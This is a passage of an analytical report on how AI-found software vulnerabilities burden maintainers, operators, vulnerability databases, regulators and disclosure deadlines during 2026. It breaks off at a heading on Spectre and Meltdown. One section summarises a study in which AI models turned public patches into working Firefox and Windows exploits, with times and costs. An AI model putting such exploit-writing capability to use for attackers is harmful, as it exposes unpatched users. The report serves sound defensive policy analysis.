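A well-founded report leaves the maintainer with much more to do. Someone has to reproduce the problem and work out whether an attacker could reach it in real use. Sometimes the documentation already warns users about the behaviour, in which case it isn't a vulnerability. If the flaw is real, the team agrees on its severity, writes a patch, traces when the mistake entered the code and writes an advisory, all while corresponding with the person who reported it. Stenberg writes in his slides that the work takes "hours to days per issue" and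 that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem, so triage seems to be the slowest stage for curl.

If triage takes four hours per report, the ten reports a day that arrived in October would need 40 hours of work a day, or five people doing nothing else. Finding flaws has no comparable minimum cost. Stenberg's slides include an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Half an hour of an engineer's time on each finding came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, not including any fixes.

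Most of the difficulty is in telling a bug from a vulnerability. In November curl received its first batch from Anthropic's scanning service, 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team's verdicts are in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

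Of the findings, 11 percent were vulnerabilities and 80 percent were bugs with no security impact, so 91 percent described real problems. The change recommended in the one completely wrong finding would have introduced the flaw it was meant to prevent. The share of vulnerabilities was below curl's average for 2026, and the share of other bugs was far above the roughly 43 percent that the team had seen earlier in the year. Some of the difference is because curl had become stricter about what it would call a vulnerability. Even so, these verdicts are a reason for caution about the large share of findings that Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed as valid. A valid finding can matter very little to security, and a maintainer has to investigate it to find that out.

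Stenberg argues against ignoring such reports because some of them are real, and neglecting those would harm users. The high-severity flaw from September, for example, arrived among dozens of minor ones, and a team that had stopped reading the reports would have missed it.

### The Linux kernel's many maintainers

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has many maintainers responsible for different parts of the code, and reports sent to its security mailing list have to be passed on to the right ones. Having many maintainers helped while the AI bug reports were invented. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, called those reports "kind of funny" and said they hadn't worried the team, according to The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026). In the same interview, published on 1 April, he said real reports had replaced them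 about a month earlier, which matches the date Stenberg gives for curl.

Real reports were harder to handle. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that they had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. People spent their time forwarding reports, or replying that someone had fixed the bug weeks ago. Netdev's *llms and the kernel security process* says the networking developers were hit hardest. The number of vulnerabilities fixed per kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), though most were lower priority and many were in old or obscure drivers. A large project has more people, but a driver specialist can't necessarily judge a networking flaw, and someone still has to sort the incoming reports.

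Torvalds blamed much of the trouble on duplicate reports from different people finding the same flaws with the same tools. The kernel's new documentation says bugs found this way often reach the security team from several researchers on the same day. Stenberg also lists duplicates among curl's problems. Duplicates waste maintainers' time, and they make slow reporting look riskier, since an attacker with a similar tool could find the same flaw that day. If a lab withheld its reports, maintainers would not be saved much work if other people reported the flaws anyway.

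### Asking for fewer reports, and asking for more

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers had described themselves as severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow down. Others asked to receive findings directly, before anyone had checked them. By then Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unchecked findings, 175 of which its model rated as high or critical in severity.

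Both requests make sense, because projects run short of time at different stages. If a team has a list of confirmed flaws and no time to design patches, another report only makes the list longer. A team with time for triage may prefer a raw finding today to a polished one in two months, especially as Anthropic's human review is a bottleneck. Its members know the code, so they may recognise a false alarm faster than an outside firm would. They can also fix related bugs together, as radare2's maintainer did. However, unchecked reports shift the work of triage from the laboratory to the project. If Anthropic had sent curl only the true vulnerabilities, the team would have had five reports to read instead of 45, but it would not have learned of the other 36 bugs.

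The burden on maintainers depends on the obligation attached to each report as well as the number of reports. In September Aisle gave curl a list of 160 bugs that it had classed as not being vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 25 September 2026, the maintainers picked out the ones they wanted to fix, in any order and with no deadline. He expressed none of the distress found in his accounts of security reports, though the list was several times longer than the queue of pending vulnerabilities. Many of the bugs came with patches, and an Aisle researcher had become one of curl's most frequent contributors that year. Whatever a lab decides about releasing its models, it could learn from this example how to send large batches of reports.

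A project's wishes can also change within weeks. curl asked to join Anthropic's scanning service in late October, days after saying its maintainers were near their limit. When the 45 findings came, Stenberg entered them in the public tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team. He reasoned that other people with capable models would probably have found and reported the same flaws separately if curl hadn't asked for them. Two weeks later, with eleven of the bugs still open, he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

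## Installing the fixes: operators, delays and failed updates

A released patch doesn't protect a computer until it is installed. A bank's servers, for example, keep running the flawed version of a program until the bank updates them. Phones and browsers mostly update themselves, but large organisations usually choose when to install an update, because changing one program can stop another from working.

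### Why installation takes so long

A careful operator first finds out which machines run the affected software and tries the update on a test system. Someone then has to approve the change, and staff wait for a maintenance window, a scheduled period when they may take the system offline. Some equipment is especially hard to patch. Industrial control systems, medical devices and other connected devices may have fixed maintenance windows, guaranteed running times or built-in software that only the manufacturer can change (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems not designed for today's threats.

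The best-known figures on installation come from the yearly data breach report by Verizon, an American telecoms company. They cover flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which operators have the most reason to fix because attackers are already using them. In 2025, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent the year before, according to CyberScoop. They partly fixed another 58 percent and left 16 percent unfixed, according to Blizine (2026). "Fully" presumably means on every affected machine, so a company that updated 990 of its 1,000 servers would count as having partly fixed the flaw. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

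AI probably didn't cause this decline. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Operators were already falling behind, and organisations had about 50 percent more of these flaws to patch than the year before.

The security company Qualys gave Verizon over a billion repair records, each covering one flaw on one machine. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 35 percent of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million cases, had no near-term prospect of repair. Yet the median time from detecting a case to closing it was only 9 days. This figure can be much shorter than Verizon's 43 days because a company may update most of its machines quickly but take weeks to reach the last few.

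Verizon suggested that these figures might show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit that no process dependent on human approval can beat. Abbasi agrees and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. But the number of repairs grew. The number of cases rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. If operators closed 73 percent of the first total within 28 days and 65 percent of the second, they closed about 59 percent more cases. Some of this growth may have taken little extra work, since one update can close a flaw on thousands of machines. The typical delay, however, stayed at nine days. So installation seems to have a minimum delay that is hard to shorten, while the number of flaws that operators can fix is easier to increase.

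### Fixes that never reach the supported versions

An operator who installs every update immediately can still be exposed. Most projects develop new code on a main branch and also support one or more released versions, which are what operators run. A fix on the main branch reaches operators only if a maintainer also applies it to the released versions, which is called backporting. This can be a lot of work, as Stenberg's 55 patches for older versions of curl show.

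Some maintainers never put their security fixes into a release. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched open-source projects for security fixes that were on the main branch but missing from the latest release. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he put his results "in the thousands" and said they included serious flaws in popular projects. Orca sells security products and the figure is Nisimi's own, so it is better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

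Nisimi says the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Backporting is largely manual, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to put features first. Some projects have automated backporting, but they forget to use the automation or it doesn't work properly. Many of the fixes mention the number of a security advisory, which makes them easier to find. An attacker can therefore read about the flaw in the project's public history while an operator running the latest release has nothing to install.

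Overloaded maintainers are presumably more likely to skip this step. A count of patched flaws, such as the one on Anthropic's dashboard, could then rise without the released versions becoming much safer.

### How a public fix reveals the flaw

An attacker can work backwards from a public fix to the flaw, as anyone could have done with wolfSSL's. This used to take specialists a long time, which gave operators time to install the update. The WannaCry worm, which spread by itself through Windows machines in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. The security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

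Xiao and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, published a study in June 2026 of how much of this time AI removes. They gave Claude models a set of recent fixes for the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages, and another set for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had roughly the information that an outsider would have had when each fix became public. They first had to trigger the flaw and crash the program, which proves that they had found it. Then they had to write a working exploit. Mythos Preview did best:

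| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first flaw | about 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The 31-minute result is the time to the first crash, not to control of the machine, and it leaves out about two hours of preparation the researchers did in advance for the whole set. The eight finished Windows exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine and cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. For Firefox, the model wrote its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla had published the first of those fixes 18 days before it released the repaired browser.

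Real attacks would be harder. The researchers tested Firefox's engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows flaws only helped someone who could already run programs on the machine. An attacker also has to find targets and avoid detection. Even so, getting patches installed takes much longer than writing exploits. An attacker who took ten times as long as Mythos Preview to write the eight Firefox exploits would finish in five days. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11, while Verizon's median was 43 days.

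Faghani's exposure window is the time between when an attacker has a working exploit and when the operator installs the fix. Suppose that, counting from the day the fix becomes public, installation takes 43 days and writing an exploit takes 30. The system is then exposed for 13 days. If AI makes the attacker 30 times as fast, the exploit takes one day and the exposure grows to 42 days. Doubling the attacker's speed again adds only half a day. Withholding the first model that can write exploits this quickly could therefore protect operators a good deal. Once attackers have such a model, withholding a faster one protects operators much less, although a stronger model might also write exploits that the first one couldn't.

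In June, restricting Mythos Preview kept a real advantage from attackers. The best public Claude model, tested with its safeguards turned off, wrote two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows ones. But a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) the same month that attackers were already using AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before operators could install the patches, though Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack across all software.

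Operators with long lists of updates usually install the most urgent ones first. Abbasi describes a minority of organisations that do this well, fixing the flaws attackers are likely to use before CISA lists them. When exploits are easy to produce, it is harder to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. It also wrote a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". If ratings like these reflect how hard an exploit is for a person to write, operators who rely on them may put off the wrong updates.

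Xiao and colleagues conclude that operators should install patches faster and that monthly releases and rollouts over several weeks no longer work. Mozilla has already moved its small Firefox updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one. But vendors spread rollouts over weeks so that if an update is faulty, only the first few machines fail and the rest can wait for a corrected version. An operator who installs everything on the first day gives up that protection.

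### The outages of November 2026

Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Several large American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, and people in government and business soon blamed the rush to patch. The evidence for that explanation varies greatly between outages.

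Microsoft's email and office services were down for roughly 24 hours from Thursday 12 November, according to Backus (2026), in *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come*. In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect that affected only the configuration used by its email gateways. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had shifted to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Under this load, the defect made servers stop responding. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, describes a cascading failure and a previously encountered bug. Planned maintenance can include security patching, so a connection with flaws found by AI is possible but not established.

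The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours the next day. A contractor replacing copper wires with fibre-optic lines had installed a new router in Arkansas. Associated Press' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026) reported that the installation set off a flood of data, with 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. A router installed in Texas three weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. The routers' maker said its devices were working properly. On 1 December, Associated Press' *FAA Ground Stop Caused by Faulty Router Installation, Officials Say* (2026) reported that the FAA blamed the installation. The router was installed for a modernisation project,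 not as a security fix, so the outage is poor evidence about vulnerability patches.

On Monday 16 November, customers of several banks had trouble with online services. JPMorgan Chase said a software bug had affected its internal systems and called it an isolated incident. A Chase spokesperson said other banks had slowed down only in transactions with Chase (Veiga, 2026, *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*). But *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America and Wells Fargo had their own outages that week, so it is unclear whether one bank's system failed or several did.

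The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, lost the use of a classified internal communications network on a Tuesday, which it attributed to "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the maintenance involved PHP, a programming language common on websites (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). The maintenance could well have been a security update, but neither the agency nor Clayton publicly mentioned a flaw found by AI.

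Clayton told the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and that no state had coordinated an attack. The FBI's deputy director said agents had found no sign of malicious activity in any of the incidents. Clayton also told the committee that patching and upgrading were becoming more frequent, and that networks combining equipment from different decades were difficult to upgrade. A few days later he predicted more outages as organisations modernise old systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). In public, he linked outages in general to patching but did not say that a fix for an AI-found flaw had caused any particular one.

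The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had gone further in private, telling members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused that week's outages. It cited three unnamed people familiar with the conversations. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) reproduces part of the story, in which an unnamed congressional official describes organisations pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. The spokesperson and the newspaper's sources may have relied on the same briefings, so their accounts may not be independent.

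These reports are compatible with the public explanations, since a faulty patch is a software bug and installing a patch is maintenance. A connection with AI-found flaws is plausible but unconfirmed for the banks and the NSA. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, said that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond the general claim that patches caused outages. The week's outages as a whole are therefore weak evidence that a lab's models found flaws too quickly.

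### Why a faster patch rate can be a loss

Even without the November outages, there is good reason to think that hurried patching breaks systems. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the number of fixes is putting pressure on staff, who don't always have time to test every update fully. An invented example shows how failed updates take up staff time. An operator's staff have 120 hours a week for updates. Testing and installing an update takes one hour, and one update in 100 breaks something, which takes 20 hours to fix. Each update then takes 1.2 hours on average, so the staff can install 100 a week.

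Suppose they cut the testing so that an update takes 36 minutes, but five in 100 now break something. The average staff time per update, including dealing with failures, rises to 1.6 hours, and the staff manage only 75 updates a week. Cutting the tests would save time only if fewer than three updates in 100 failed. The example leaves out the benefit of closing a dangerous flaw sooner and the harm to customers during an outage, which for a bank or an air traffic network could far outweigh the staff time. For a flaw that attackers are already using, an operator might sensibly accept a much higher risk of failure.

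Remediation capacity should therefore include only the updates that operators can install safely. Operators can increase it by spending more. According to Forlini, Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. Few operators could afford this. The hiring also suggests that limiting access to a model doesn't spare operators a surge of repairs, because they still have to fix any flaws the model exposes in their systems.

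An AI lab could spare operators some rounds of testing by reporting related flaws together, so that vendors can fix them in a single release. But in open-source software, waiting for a larger release gives attackers more time to study the fixes that are already public.

Operators' long-term needs depend on whether the surge of flaws subsides. If it does, as Steinhauer expects, they need temporary help and some tolerance for disruption. If more advanced models keep finding more flaws, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told the Washington Sun they would, operators need systems they can update often without breaking, and they will have to replace many old ones. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. Both measures would leave operators with fewer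 urgent updates to install, though rewriting old software is itself a large change that operators have to test.

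## Regulators and public vulnerability databases

An operator deciding which updates to install first usually consults public records that identify the affected software and score each flaw's severity. Public bodies run the main databases of these records, and others receive reports of attacks, supervise banks and utilities, or approve changes to certain products. A surge of findings can overload any of these bodies, but how badly depends on what triggers their work. Database staff have to process every disclosed flaw, whereas a regulator may hear only about the flaws that attackers have used.

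### Issuing CVE records

The CVE Program assigns the numbers that vendors and operators use to refer to flaws. MITRE, a non-profit company, runs it under a contract with CISA, and hundreds of vendors, open-source projects and security companies also issue numbers. With so many issuers, the program has kept issuing records even though the year's total passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). On 19 November, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still quoted a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year.

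The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August report that one issuer was grouping several vulnerabilities into a single record, citing rising volumes and efficiency. Board members worried that this would disrupt security tools, which track vulnerabilities one by one. The minutes for 2 September describe a plan to make one vulnerability per record mandatory, by changing "SHOULD" to "MUST" in the rule, and to prepare penalties that could end in an issuer's removal.

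Grouped records would do little harm to an operator who only wants to install the update, which fixes all the flaws at once. But an operator checking whether someone broke in through one of those flaws before the update needs the details of that flaw.

The board is also trying out new issuers through its Frontier AI Researcher pilot, which is for organisations that can use advanced AI to find flaws on a large scale. According to the CVE Program's minutes for 19 August, the board discussed how such work affects duplicate findings, disclosure and credit. A laboratory that issued its own records would take some work off other issuers, but people would still have to check and complete those records.

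Incomplete records are already a problem, and CISA published a plan in September to improve their quality. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said the plan would not affect the most important problem, which is that "a huge and growing percentage" of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Without one, an operator's tools can't automatically match the record to the machines that need the update.

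CISA's role in the program is also uncertain. Its contract for the program nearly lapsed in 2025, and budget cuts have led some experts to ask whether another organisation should take over. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June on a proposal to put the agency's role into law.

### The National Vulnerability Database

For years a second public database, the National Vulnerability Database, filled many of the gaps in CVE records. Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) enrich the records for it by adding severity scores and lists of affected products. They enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). But about 48,000 new records appeared that year, according to a count quoted in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), and NIST had been unable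 to clear a backlog that began in early 2024.

In 2026 the gap grew too wide for NIST to close by working harder. NIST processed about 115 records a day in 2025, but about 316 a day appeared from 1 January to 13 November 2026. In April 2026, Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

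NIST changed its rules on 15 April to give priority to flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets an official definition of "critical". It aims to process the exploited flaws within one business day, IT Pro reported. Other records go into the database without enrichment, although users can request it by email. NIST also moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the issuer had already supplied one.

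In Faghani's terms, NIST cut arrivals because it could not raise capacity enough. The remaining work has moved to operators. A small company whose accounting software is not a priority for NIST must rely on the vendor's severity score and may have to work out which versions are affected, as may thousands of other companies. NIST is looking for ways to automate the work and asked experts to advise it by 13 October on using AI to repair the database, according to *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026).

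NIST could have many more records to enrich. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Many are presumably in the partners' internal systems, where vulnerabilities don't get CVE records. But if a quarter of the 129,000 did get them, enriching those records alone would take NIST about nine months at its 2025 pace.

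Still, NIST's backlog is a weak reason to delay a model. Vendors can write and release a fix without waiting for enrichment, so the backlog doesn't limit how many flaws they repair. Missing enrichment does make it harder for operators to choose between updates, but that problem began two years before the surge.

### Exploited flaws and the Cyber Resilience Act

CISA's list of exploited flaws grows much more slowly than the number of CVE records. Federal civilian agencies must fix each flaw on the list by a deadline. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions up to 27 November, or about one a day, compared with 224 in 2025. In early December, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* showed 75 flaws whose deadlines had passed in the previous 60 days.

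The European Union's new reporting duty also focuses on exploited flaws. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, though products such as cars and medical devices have their own rules. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but Article 14, on reporting, took effect on 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their products once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, and to report severe security incidents that affect those products.

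Suppose a router maker learns that criminals are using a flaw in its routers. It must send an early warning within 24 hours. Within 72 hours of learning of the attacks, it must send a fuller notice with what it knows about the flaw, the attacks and any steps users can take. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The company sends all three through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and they go both to ENISA and to a national incident-response team, normally in the country where the company has its main EU base.

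Under this rule, a manufacturer that received 372 reports in one night, as radare2's maintainer did, would have to notify the authorities only of flaws that attackers were using. The authorities therefore avoid a flood of paperwork, but they can't use the notifications to measure manufacturers' backlogs.

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and, subject to a risk assessment, sell only products with no known exploitable vulnerabilities. A long list of confirmed but unfixed flaws could then become a legal problem for a company launching a product, even if nobody has attacked the product.

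### Would a flood of exploited flaws break the rule?

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that the Act can cope with a surge in discovered flaws but not in exploited ones. The Act doesn't require manufacturers to fix everything, so a company with more flaws than it can fix can comply by fixing the most dangerous ones first and documenting its reasons. The reporting duty in Article 14, however, depends on exploitation being rare and noticeable. If AI agents attack connected products all the time, manufacturers may have evidence of exploitation for almost every flaw or, because such attacks leave fainter traces, for almost none. In either case, the authorities would no longer learn much from a report. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, develops AI security agents like those the paper recommends as the remedy.

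Evidence from 2026 partly supports the claim that more discoveries needn't mean many more reports under Article 14. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large American firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, but the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change. If that held everywhere, a surge of discoveries would add hardly any reports. But attackers presumably had no access to Mythos Preview at the time, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen after a general release.

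Figures for all software are less reassuring. According to Cornelißen, the security company VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws under attack has stayed at about 1.4 percent. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, to roughly 1,400 by mid-November from 670 in all of 2025. That is still only four or five a day, which ENISA and the national teams could probably handle, especially as some of the flaws will be in products that aren't sold in the EU.

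Mayoral-Vilches's claim that constant attacks would make the trigger useless is less convincing. Article 14 applies to each exploited vulnerability, not to each attack, so a thousand break-ins through one flaw require one set of reports. Probing alone doesn't require a report, because the manufacturer needs reliable evidence that someone exploited the flaw. AI agents would swamp the platform only if they exploited many more separate flaws. They might, given how quickly Mythos Preview wrote exploits in Xiao and colleagues' tests. If attackers used a tenth of the flaws published in 2026, manufacturers worldwide would learn of about 30 newly exploited ones a day.

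The paper also cites data in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to an exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Those data cover only flaws for which someone wrote an exploit, so they show that exploits are arriving sooner but not that attackers are using a larger share of flaws. The worry that attacks by AI agents leave fainter traces is harder to answer, because if manufacturers can't detect those attacks, the authorities may receive few reports just when attacks are most common.

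Mayoral-Vilches predicts that officials will have to reinterpret what triggers the duty, but would count a standard that stays stable and workable through 2028 as evidence against this. The duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell.

### China's two-day rule

In China, regulations in force since 1 September 2021 require the vendor of a network product to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. If a scan found 372 real flaws in a Chinese vendor's router, the vendor would have to report them all within two days, almost certainly before it had fixed most of them.

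The ministry therefore collects details of unfixed flaws. Microsoft warned in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that parts of the Chinese government might stockpile such reports and turn them into weapons. An AI lab that privately reports a flaw to a Chinese vendor can expect the ministry to know about it within two days. Under Article 14, by contrast, the authorities learn of an unfixed flaw only if attackers already have it.

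China may not yet have had a surge like the American one. Mosk found no comparable increase in public disclosures by Chinese firms, and Anthropic's terms bar those firms from using its models. If they gained access to equally strong models, the ministry's workload could grow as fast as their discoveries. Restricting a model by country can therefore spare a government a surge in reports, but it leaves that country's vendors with flaws they haven't found.

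### Supervisors and products that need fresh approval

American banks must report failures to their supervisors, but not individual flaws. Since 2022 they have had 36 hours to tell their main federal regulator about an incident that seriously disrupts their services. A failed software upgrade can count, so hurried patches may give these regulators more work than the flaws themselves. Regulators have also acted before any incident. Mosk notes that in April 2026 the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about the risks of Anthropic's newest model.

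Finding more vulnerabilities creates more work for power companies, even if nobody attacks the flaws. A North American reliability standard, CIP-007, requires these companies to assess new security patches for their more important systems at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install any applicable patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. Every additional patch needs an assessment and gives auditors more records to check.

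A regulator can delay a fix when the changed product needs its approval. In August 2016, an investment firm and a security company publicly claimed that attackers could take control of heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later bought. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a security update for the pacemakers on 23 August 2017. About 465,000 pacemakers in the United States were eligible, and patients had to visit a clinic to get the update. The dates don't show how much of the intervening year the FDA spent reviewing the update and how much Abbott spent writing and testing it. The FDA had good reason to be careful, since a faulty update could stop a pacemaker from working.

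Regulators can let manufacturers patch most products without a new review or assessment. The FDA's position is that manufacturers usually don't need its review for changes that only strengthen security. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, and a security update that leaves the product's purpose unchanged generally doesn't count as one.

Mayoral-Vilches recommends reopening a product's assessment when attackers' abilities change significantly, even if the product has not changed. If the EU adopted that rule, the release of a stronger model could require many manufacturers to reassess their products at the same time. Regulators and outside assessors would then have a much stronger reason to care about the timing of model releases.

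## Embargoes and disclosure deadlines

For decades, security researchers have used embargoes and deadlines to give people time to fix flaws before publishing them. A lab that holds back a model until people can handle its findings would be applying the same idea to a whole capability. So it matters how well embargoes and deadlines work for single flaws, and whether they still work now that AI finds so many.

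### Why researchers set deadlines

A vendor can easily put off fixing a secret flaw. The repair costs money and delays other work, and customers who don't know about the flaw can't complain. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the vendor because customers will soon hear about the flaw. Publication also lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. But if the deadline passes before a fix is ready, attackers get the details of a flaw that users can't yet patch.

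Google and Microsoft argued over disclosure deadlines in 2015. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. That January it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes the dispute as a quarrel over a rigid 90-day policy. In February, Google began allowing up to 14 extra days when a vendor had a fix nearly ready.

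Google Project Zero still gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Its *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws it reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) says that if the vendor fixes a flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. Google added this period to encourage businesses to patch and to reduce opportunistic attacks, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. For flaws that attackers are already using, Project Zero allows only 7 days.

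Other organisations chose different limits. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days. Linux distributors prepare updates together on a private mailing list, where a flaw may stay secret for at most 14 days. In May 2026 Anthropic described terms close to Project Zero's, but its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* now sets much shorter deadlines.

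| Organisation | Deadline if there is no patch | Publication after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days later |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Usually alongside the vendor's release |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually alongside the vendor's release |
| Linux distributors' list | 14 days, preferably under 7 | When the distributors release their updates |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 90 days | About 45 days later |
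| Anthropic, current terms | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | Once the patch is out |

The Linux distributors can manage with two weeks because they usually learn of a flaw when a fix exists or is close, and only need to build and test their own packages. A vendor that starts from a bare report needs more time because it must also develop the fix. Hardware takes longer still, since a phone maker may have to wait for a chip maker's fix before preparing its own. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, announced a trial meant to shorten such waits. The team now publicly names the vendor and product within about a week of each report, without describing the flaw.

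Many small projects have no fixed terms for disclosure. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that GitHub's private advisories have no field for a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the finder must agree on one.

### What happens to a deadline when reports arrive in bulk

A deadline works best on a vendor who could finish sooner by prioritizing the repair, but a volunteer with dozens of urgent reports can't prioritize them all. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, according to comments that Willison (2026) quotes. The wait for a CVE number had grown from two or three days to three to four weeks, which would use up most of a 30-day deadline.

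Anthropic's own figures suggest that about 970 of the reports open on 22 May were still open on 2 November, at least 164 days after they were filed, which is longer than any deadline in the table. This estimate assumes that every patch maintainers made between those dates was for a report already open on 22 May. Duplicates may make the estimate too high, but some of the patches were surely for newer reports, which would make it too low.

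Publishing all of these on schedule would give attackers hundreds of flaws that users couldn't patch, but if Anthropic waited, maintainers would learn that it doesn't strictly enforce the deadline. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed this problem about three weeks after the disclosure dashboard opened. By then, ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions for a "compelling security-related reason". That is sensible for one difficult flaw, but a lab that needed the exception for hundreds of reports would in effect be deciding case by case when to publish.

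### Spectre and Meltdown

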